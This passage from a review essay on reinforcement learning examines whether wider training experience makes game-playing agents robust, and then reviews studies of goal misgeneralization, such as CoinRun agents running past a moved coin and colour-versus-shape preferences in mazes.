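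In several of the 60 game versions tested, agents trained without noise earned more reward than agents trained with it. On the hardest Pac-Man grid, this happened at both noise levels and with both learning methods. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts also did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. But in one comparison on the easiest Pac-Man grid, agents trained with noise did better.

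The proposed explanation is that the results depend on which moves the two groups tried in which states. Training without noise was as good or better when both groups had explored much the same moves and states, but the agents trained with noise tended to do better when exploration differed a lot. However, the paper also reports positive correlations (0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong) between the difference in exploration and the advantage of training without noise. As defined, these would mean that the advantage grew as exploration differed more, which is the opposite of what the text and the group averages show. The researchers may have reversed a sign.

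Similar exploration would explain why training without noise does little harm, but not why it can help. One possibility is that noise slows learning. In a preprint of the same paper, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) list a fixed step size of 0.05, so lucky and unlucky results keep shifting the agent's value estimates, and noise makes those shifts larger. An agent that trains without noise may therefore learn more accurate values from the same number of episodes.

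If this is right, longer training with gradually smaller steps should reduce or remove the effect. Bono and colleagues report that the advantage lasted until learning levelled off, and that deep Q-networks trained for 10,000 episodes on Pac-Man gave similar results. This makes it less likely that the effect comes simply from too few episodes, but neither test used gradually smaller steps.

The results also don't show that the agents can handle states they have never visited. A table has no useful information about such a state, so the agents can only guess. Their good scores must come mainly from states they had visited or from states where a bad guess did little harm. Pac-Man has many states of the second kind, because each step loses only one point and finishing the game earns 500. With no ghost nearby, a step in the wrong direction and back loses just two points. Bono and colleagues measured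 total reward rather than errors in each state, so we can't tell from their results how much of the agents' success came from each kind of state.

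## Does wider training experience make an agent robust?

An obvious remedy for an agent that plays badly in states it has rarely seen is to train it on more kinds of state. Researchers have added levels, encouraged exploration, started games from different positions and trained varied teams of players, and each method has improved play in some games. It is less clear whether the agents learned better rules or just became familiar with more states.

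### More levels

In the Procgen video games, researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) varied the number from 100 to 100,000. Agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones, and some games required about 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In an earlier study of the game CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues (2019) still found a noticeable gap after training agents on 16,000 levels.

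Each Procgen agent played for 200 million steps, however many levels it had, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while one with 100,000 levels averaged only 2,000. Even so, in many games the agents' scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. An agent that memorised a separate route for each level would find a larger set harder to learn, so these agents were probably learning skills that many levels share.

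Training on many levels requires a level generator and a lot of play. The number of levels needed also depends on the learning method, as LEEP's better performance than PPO in Maze suggests. Serious errors can remain even after training on many levels, as they did in the lava grids.

### More exploration of the same levels

When new levels aren't available, an agent can explore the existing ones more thoroughly. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2023 by running several copies of an agent at once, each with a different reward for trying unfamiliar moves. Some copies therefore kept exploring until training ended, and the agents did better on new levels. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, examine why this helps and what its drawbacks are.

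The simplest example is a small cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. It has four versions, each with a different background colour and starting arm. An agent that always takes the shortest route sees each colour with only one move, so it can learn to choose moves by colour instead of position. If it also visits the other arms in every version, it sees each colour with all four moves, and colour no longer indicates which move to make. Standard PPO agents solved all four versions but failed on a new one with a white background. Agents that practised from every arm handled the white version too.

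A larger test used Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Agents trained on 200 layouts and played 200 others, whose combinations of doorways and goal never occurred in training. No move changes the doorways or the goal, so agents could not reach any test state during training. When Weltevrede and colleagues added some random moves to a deep Q-network's stored experience, its training score barely changed and its test score rose slightly, but its value estimates for the training layouts became less accurate.

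The cause is similar to the reason agents overrate moves in offline learning. After a random move, the agent may never see how good play would have continued, so it relies on an estimate that nothing corrects.

Their remedy, Explore-Go, lets the agent finish what it starts:

1. At the start of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps, ignoring the game's rewards.
2. It treats the state it has reached as the start of a new episode.
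3. It plays on for reward and trains only on this second part.

Explore-Go raised test scores in Four Rooms with both deep Q-networks and PPO. Two other versions of the deep Q-network, one using the method of Jiang and colleagues and one with a much larger reward for exploration, explored more of the possible states and moves than Explore-Go did. But they learned less accurate values and did worse on the test layouts. Visiting more states therefore seems to help most when the agent also learns accurate values for them. Weltevrede and colleagues note that their experiments don't fully isolate this trade-off between exploration and accuracy, since the methods also differ in other ways.

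The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about the game's rewards from its exploratory steps, although they count towards its total training steps. PPO also needs a second agent to do the exploring, and its training score in Four Rooms fell. In most of the tests, the agent had to reach a particular place, with no opponent to exploit its mistakes.

### Starting self-play from stored positions

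An AlphaZero agent normally starts every training game from the empty board and varies its moves most in the first few turns. It therefore meets less variety late in the game. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, propose Go-Exploit, which changes where the games start:

1. Keep an archive of positions from earlier play.
2. With a fixed probability, start the next game from the empty board. Otherwise, start from a position picked at random from the archive.
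3. Play the game as usual, varying the first few moves after the new start.
4. Train on the game and update the archive.

The archive can hold positions from the games or positions that the tree search examined, including many that no game reached. Trudeau and Bowling tried two versions of each and trained 30 agents per version. The table shows how often these agents beat standard AlphaZero agents trained for the same number of steps.

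| Archive | Connect Four, halfway | Connect Four, end | 9 × 9 Go, a third of the way | 9 × 9 Go, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions played | 54% | 64% | 79% | 64% |
| Recent positions played | 48% | 59% | 80% | 66% |
| Random sample of positions searched | 51% | 60% | 79% | 67% |
| Recent positions searched | 58% | 63% | 75% | 65% |

All four versions of Go-Exploit finished ahead of AlphaZero in both Connect Four and Go, though their lead in Go shrank during training. In Connect Four, AlphaZero with different settings could eventually match Go-Exploit's win rate against a fixed opponent, but it took longer.

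Go-Exploit's networks also predicted game results better. In Connect Four, the average value loss in positions from the agents' own games was 0.196 for AlphaZero and 0.151 to 0.170 for Go-Exploit. In positions that the search had examined, it was 0.161 for AlphaZero and 0.108 to 0.136 for Go-Exploit. In seven of the eight comparisons between a Go-Exploit version and AlphaZero across both games, Go-Exploit's proportional advantage was larger in the searched positions, as broader experience should produce, since many of these lie off the path the agent played. But each agent was tested on positions from its own games, and the labels were the results of its own play rather than an oracle's values, so a lower loss may partly mean that its games were more predictable.

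Shorter games, rather than wider coverage, may be the main reason for the gains. A game that starts halfway through ends sooner, so the agent gets more results for the same number of moves. In Connect Four, AlphaZero completed an average of 147 games per training step and Go-Exploit more than 323. Trudeau and Bowling consider both explanations but don't test them separately.

### Returning to the hardest positions

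Go-Exploit picks from its archive without regard to difficulty, so it spends many games on positions the agent already plays well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, start half of all training games from positions where the agent's predictions went wrong. They measure this by a quantity they call regret:

regret(s) = average of (V − z)² over the positions from s to the end of the game.

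Regret is the squared difference between V, the search's estimate for the chosen move, and z, the final result, averaged over the remaining positions. If the agent estimated 0.8 in every remaining position and then lost (z = −1), the regret is 1.8² = 3.24. After each game, a small added network picks the position likely to have the highest regret. The agent keeps 100 such positions and favours those with the highest regret when choosing where to start. After replaying a position, it averages the old regret with the new, so the position moves down the list only as its results improve.

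The table compares the agents at the end of training. Ratings are in Elo points relative to AlphaZero, and a 77-point lead means an expected score of about 61%. The last three columns give win rates against an established program for each game.

| Game | Go-Exploit's rating | Regret method's rating | AlphaZero's win rate | Go-Exploit's win rate | Regret method's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
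| 9 × 9 Go | −20 | +76 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 × 10 Othello | +20 | +70 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11 × 11 Hex | −38 | +84 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The regret method did best in every comparison. It also improved an agent that was already strong, raising its win rate against KataGo in 9 × 9 Go from 69% to 78% during 40 more rounds of training. Continued training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit left the win rate at about 70%. The added network made each round about 25% slower for a small agent and 3% slower for a larger one.

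Go-Exploit's results depended on the opponent. In Go and Hex, it was rated below AlphaZero based on games against a half-trained AlphaZero agent, but it did better than AlphaZero against outside programs. Those programs probably lead the game into less familiar positions, so training from varied starting positions may help most against unfamiliar opponents. Each experiment was run only twice per game, so this pattern could also be chance.

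Tsai and colleagues report that average regret in the stored positions fell from 0.66 to 0.30 in Go, with smaller falls in Othello and Hex. Some of this would happen without learning. A position enters the store because one game went unexpectedly badly, and the next game from it will often be less surprising. A position leaves when it has the lowest regret in the store, so positions will tend to have low regret when they leave. High regret can also come from a correct estimate followed by a later mistake. An oracle could show whether the agent's moves in these positions improved.

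### Correcting values in rarely visited positions

Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions to check them all. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero agents on 500,000 games of it. The agents played optimally with search, but their value estimates were least accurate in positions they had rarely or never visited. Sometimes a network chose a winning move while predicting a loss.

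VISA-VIS, the proposed remedy, changes training in two ways. For each training position, the agent compares rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies and adds to its training data the one whose predicted value differs most from the original's. It also chooses some of its training moves using only the value network, looking one move ahead, which pushes its values and move choices toward agreement. In tic-tac-toe, the share of positions with a squared value error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%.

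To test larger games, Grupen and colleagues made standard AlphaZero play the move it ranked lowest, in order to find endgame positions it misjudged. They did not use these positions for further training.

| Game | Positions found | Squared value error, AlphaZero | Squared value error, VISA-VIS | Disagreement, AlphaZero | Disagreement, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
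| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The reported improvements of 55% in value error and 76% in disagreement come from 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe. They are large, but the remaining errors are still serious. A network that predicted a draw in every position would have a squared error of 0 in draws and 1 in all others, so its average could not exceed 1. The average for VISA-VIS was above 1 in both games. The test also favours the new method, because it uses positions that AlphaZero had got wrong. A fair comparison would include new AlphaZero agents that played no part in choosing the positions.

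Disagreement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares the agent's move probabilities with a set computed from the value estimates, in which each move's probability is proportional to e raised to its value. Values stay between −1 and 1, so this second set can never be heavily concentrated on one move. With one winning move and six losing ones, perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 55%. An agent that always plays it would then have a disagreement of 0.59, which is higher than the VISA-VIS average in Connect Four. Lower disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean better moves.

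In ordinary tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues also trained an AlphaZero agent from random legal positions, so that it visited every state many times. This eliminated the worst value errors, those above 3, but the agent's move choices and values, which come from two parts of the network, disagreed more than those of standard AlphaZero. Such full coverage is impossible in games with too many positions to visit.

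### A varied team of chess players

Self-play can narrow an agent's experience because both sides share the same habits. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained ten AlphaZero chess players in one network, with an extra input identifying each player. Nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The bonus fell to zero once their styles differed by a set amount. The tenth, called player 0, was trained only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero agent.

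Player 0 finished about 30 Elo points above standard AlphaZero in games that began from 74 different openings. Picking the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points. The picks were based on results from other games with the same opening and opponent, so a team facing a new opponent would have to find the best player for each opening by trial and error to gain the extra 20 points.

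Zahavy and colleagues also tested the agents on puzzles, many of which experts chose because they are hard for chess programs. In the table, "team's choice" means that all ten players searched and a formula picked one of their answers without using the solution. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's choice | Any player |
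|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

Player 0 did better than AlphaZero on four of the five sets, probably because it trained on more varied games. The team used ten times as much search as a single player, which would help even without variety. But on the Lichess puzzles, a varied team also beat repeated attempts by player 0 alone. These results come from one training run of each kind. Nearly half of the Penrose puzzles were not solved by any of the ten players.

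### More familiar states or a better rule?

All these methods add states to training, so agents may play better only because fewer test states are unfamiliar. An agent that had only memorised more states would still fail in states outside the larger training set.

Zahavy and colleagues tested this with the Penrose puzzles, which include variants of two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose. The agent has to judge whether each position is won, drawn or lost. They started half of AlphaZero's training games from puzzle positions but did not give it the solutions. The agents in this experiment had less training and search than those in the previous table, which may explain the low first figure.

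| Puzzles used as starting positions | Test puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full set | 3.6% |
| The full set | The same set | 96.2% |
| 36 picked at random | The other 17 | 88.2% |
| 36, with one Penrose position and all its variants left out | The 17 left out | 11.8% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both agents trained on 36 puzzles and faced 17 new ones, and only the similarity between training and test differed much. The agent that had practised close variants of the test puzzles solved 15, so it wasn't relying on memory of exact positions. The other agent, tested on a wholly new family of puzzles, solved 2. Here, wider training helped with positions closely related to the practised ones, but hardly with any others. The task may exaggerate the success on variants, since an agent could solve many of them just by recognising that a certain kind of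 blocked position is a draw.

The coloured grid gives the opposite result. The extra practice helped by removing a false clue, which left the agent with a better rule. It used only the four original colours, so it didn't make the white background more familiar. The Four Rooms results support this on a larger scale, because practice within the training layouts improved play in unreachable ones. Some of the unreachable layouts may still have closely resembled training layouts, and Weltevrede and colleagues didn't report scores by similarity.

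A more decisive test would compare agents at equal distances from their own training states. Suppose a narrowly trained agent errs in 5% of familiar positions and 40% of positions that differ from the nearest familiar one by two pieces. If a widely trained agent also errs in 40% of positions two pieces away from its own, larger training set, the wider training has only made more positions familiar. If it errs in 10% of them, and the positions are equally difficult, it has probably learned a better rule. A simple program that copies the best move from the most similar stored position would be a useful baseline, because an agent that only retrieves what it has seen shouldn't beat it by much.

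None of these studies makes that comparison. The work on Go-Exploit and regret measures playing strength, and doesn't separate positions that the wider training included from those it left out. Grupen and colleagues have exact values but don't sort the test positions in their larger games by distance from the training set. Connect Four would suit such a test well, because researchers can record every position an agent trains on and look up the correct value of any other.

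## Can an agent stay skilled in unfamiliar states and still fail?

An agent can also lose a game it has the skill to win because it pursues the wrong goal. If something always accompanied the reward in training, the agent may learn to pursue that instead. The mistake shows only in states where pursuing that thing no longer leads to the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behaviour, so an agent pursues a goal if its moves score well on it, whether or not the network contains anything like an aim. The paper calls a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent could also do the intended task in the new states, with at most a little extra training. An agent that couldn't do the task even then has lost its skill.

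Shah and colleagues made one agent fail in two ways. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training a partner often demonstrated the correct order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that used a wrong order, it still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the partner and repeatedly lost points. It scored far worse than a player that moved at random, although its input included the rewards it had just received.

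### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, enough for the agents to handle obstacles and enemies in new levels. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

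Langosco and colleagues counted a failure of skill when the player died or got stuck, and a failure of goal when the player reached the end without the coin. They measured skill failures on levels like those used in training and goal failures on levels with moved coins, so the two rates can't be added to get a total for either set. They show the rates only in a graph.

In a replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the trained *CoinRun* agent took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right, choosing among its moves at random, took it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.6 points can't be chance, but it may have nothing to do with seeking the coin, because an agent that avoids monsters survives to run into more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind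 it.

Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so they probably didn't ignore it completely.

### How many levels must separate the goals?

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue the wrong goal much less often, and larger shares reduced these failures further. The original 100,000 levels had varied almost everything except the coin's position.

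Having 2% of levels distinguish the intended goal from its substitute isn't always enough to prevent the agent from learning the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games and varied the share of levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the substitute goal is to go to the corner. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and the substitute goal is to collect keys. It was only about 1% in a third game, where the cheese is usually on a dish.

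Training does little to correct an agent that pursues a substitute goal if that goal rarely differs from the intended one, because the mistake barely lowers the average score. The same is true of rare errors in a board game. If each level is worth between 0 and 1 point and the two goals differ in 1% of levels, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 points per level on average.

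Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training more often on levels with high regret, meaning the best possible score minus the agent's own. (Tsai and colleagues used "regret" to mean a prediction error.) Regret is high on a level where the mouse runs to an empty corner, so the method trains on such levels more often. If the agent can see the whole level and its regret is at most ε on every level, its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

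In practice, success depended on how well the method estimated regret. The strongest version, which made altered copies of difficult levels and calculated the best possible score exactly, worked well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the same version had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely happened to open many chests in the levels that distinguished the goals, so the estimates there were probably too low.

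### Scoring the same moves twice

An unskilled agent and one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal both have high error rates when their moves are scored against the intended goal. To tell them apart, researchers can score the same moves again using the optimal values for the goal the agent may be pursuing instead.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions, with the coin to its left and the end of the level to its right. Moving left is best for reaching the coin, moving right is best for reaching the end, and moving up or down is wrong for both goals.

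| Agent's behaviour | Errors against the coin goal | Errors against the end goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the coin | 0% | 100% |
| Always moves towards the end | 100% | 0% |
| Moves towards the end 80% of the time, otherwise at random | 95% | 15% |
| Always moves at random | 75% | 75% |

The random agent makes frequent mistakes on both goals, while the misdirected agents do so only on the coin goal. Judged on that goal alone, they look even worse than the random agent.

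The test also needs states in which the coin and the end of the level lie in the same direction. A misdirected agent plays well in those states, so errors there point to a lack of skill. In states where the two goals conflict, an agent that pursues one goal without error must make errors when judged by the other.

In games without an oracle for each move, researchers can make a rougher comparison using total rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the expected pattern in their ordinary agents, which earned high rewards in levels where the goals agreed. In levels where the goals conflicted, the agents earned little reward under the intended goal and a lot under the substitute goal.

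Some agents pursue a mix of the intended goal and an unintended one. In a gridworld that Shah and colleagues designed, apples earn reward and shields only protect the agent from monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields almost always useful. In 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed every monster, so this agent's own good play brought it to unfamiliar states where shields were useless. There it kept collecting shields, and it still collected apples but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes did. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem.

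### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the network receives it, which made the line disappear in about half the mazes but the gem in only about 20%.

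Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and the agent could always reach one without crossing the other. They trained more than 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting numbers and its training mazes. Every agent then played 1,000 test mazes for each pair of objects.

The researchers measured skill and preference separately. Skill was the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. Preference was how often the agent reached each object first. An agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

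Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents preferred the gem. When the line was green, many of them preferred the line, while others continued to prefer the gem. Most of the agents kept their skill in both tests.

The suggested cause is that computers store pictures as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red with green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red values, the green values or both, and nothing in training favours any of these. In a second group of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line.

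However, colour values don't explain everything. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to find a red line on black, which appears only in the red values. They expected these agents to behave alike, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

### What can one trained agent show?

If half of all agents prefer the line and half prefer the gem, a researcher who trains one agent will report a clear preference that was decided by chance, however many mazes the test includes. Training three agents doesn't solve the problem, because all three will agree a quarter of the time. Even if 63% of agents preferred the line, three trained agents would all prefer the gem about one time in 20. For 100 trained agents to all prefer the gem that often, the share of agents preferring the line would have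 to be only about 3%.

Researchers need to train far larger groups of agents to observe rare behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another agent did worse than random play when both lines had a single basic colour, such as red or blue. If one agent in 512 has some trait, a researcher who trains three agents has a 0.6% chance of seeing it, and would need to train about 1,530 for a 95% chance.

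One case is also too few to estimate how common a trait is. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. A strong preference across 1,000 mazes is too consistent to be a chance result of the test, even though searching 512 agents for anything unusual is bound to turn up something.

A single agent can prove that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Published examples are also a poor guide to how common it is, partly because many were designed to show the failure, as Shah and colleagues note of their own.

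### Can a substitute goal explain anything?

Someone can invent a goal that fits any series of moves perfectly. For example, if an agent is stuck in a corner, the goal could be to stay there. A substitute goal chosen after watching the agent may therefore only describe what it did.

Shah and colleagues try to limit this by requiring that the agent score close to the maximum on a non-trivial task. That rules out the stuck agent, but several goals can still fit what an agent does. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" describe the same behaviour.

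A proposed goal must predict what the agent will do in a new test, and rival goals must predict something different. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there or come back to it, while one that moves right should go straight through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates values gave its highest estimate just before the wall, which fits seeking the wall better than moving right. "Move right" correctly predicted the agent's moves, but that doesn't show that the whole network has one goal.

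"Move right" could also be a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a player moving through a gridworld was heading for some square rather than reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for paths to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

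Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested prediction on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one object first and then on another. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

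probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. The first two results therefore predict the third. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. They were right for 89.7% of these pairs, compared with about half for guessing, so the scores do more than redescribe past choices. The agent had already faced the same objects in other pairs, so this tests consistency more than behaviour towards entirely new objects.

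They also predicted preferences from an agent's training history alone. A model fitted only to agents trained on one object gave useful predictions for agents trained on two. It did better than a version that considered only the latest object, because preferences from the first stage often remained after the second. Two agents that finished training on the same task can therefore pursue different objects in an unfamiliar maze.

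Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the reverse of the 2022 result, so small agents don't generally favour one over the other. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so some of the differences they attribute to history may come from the random seed.
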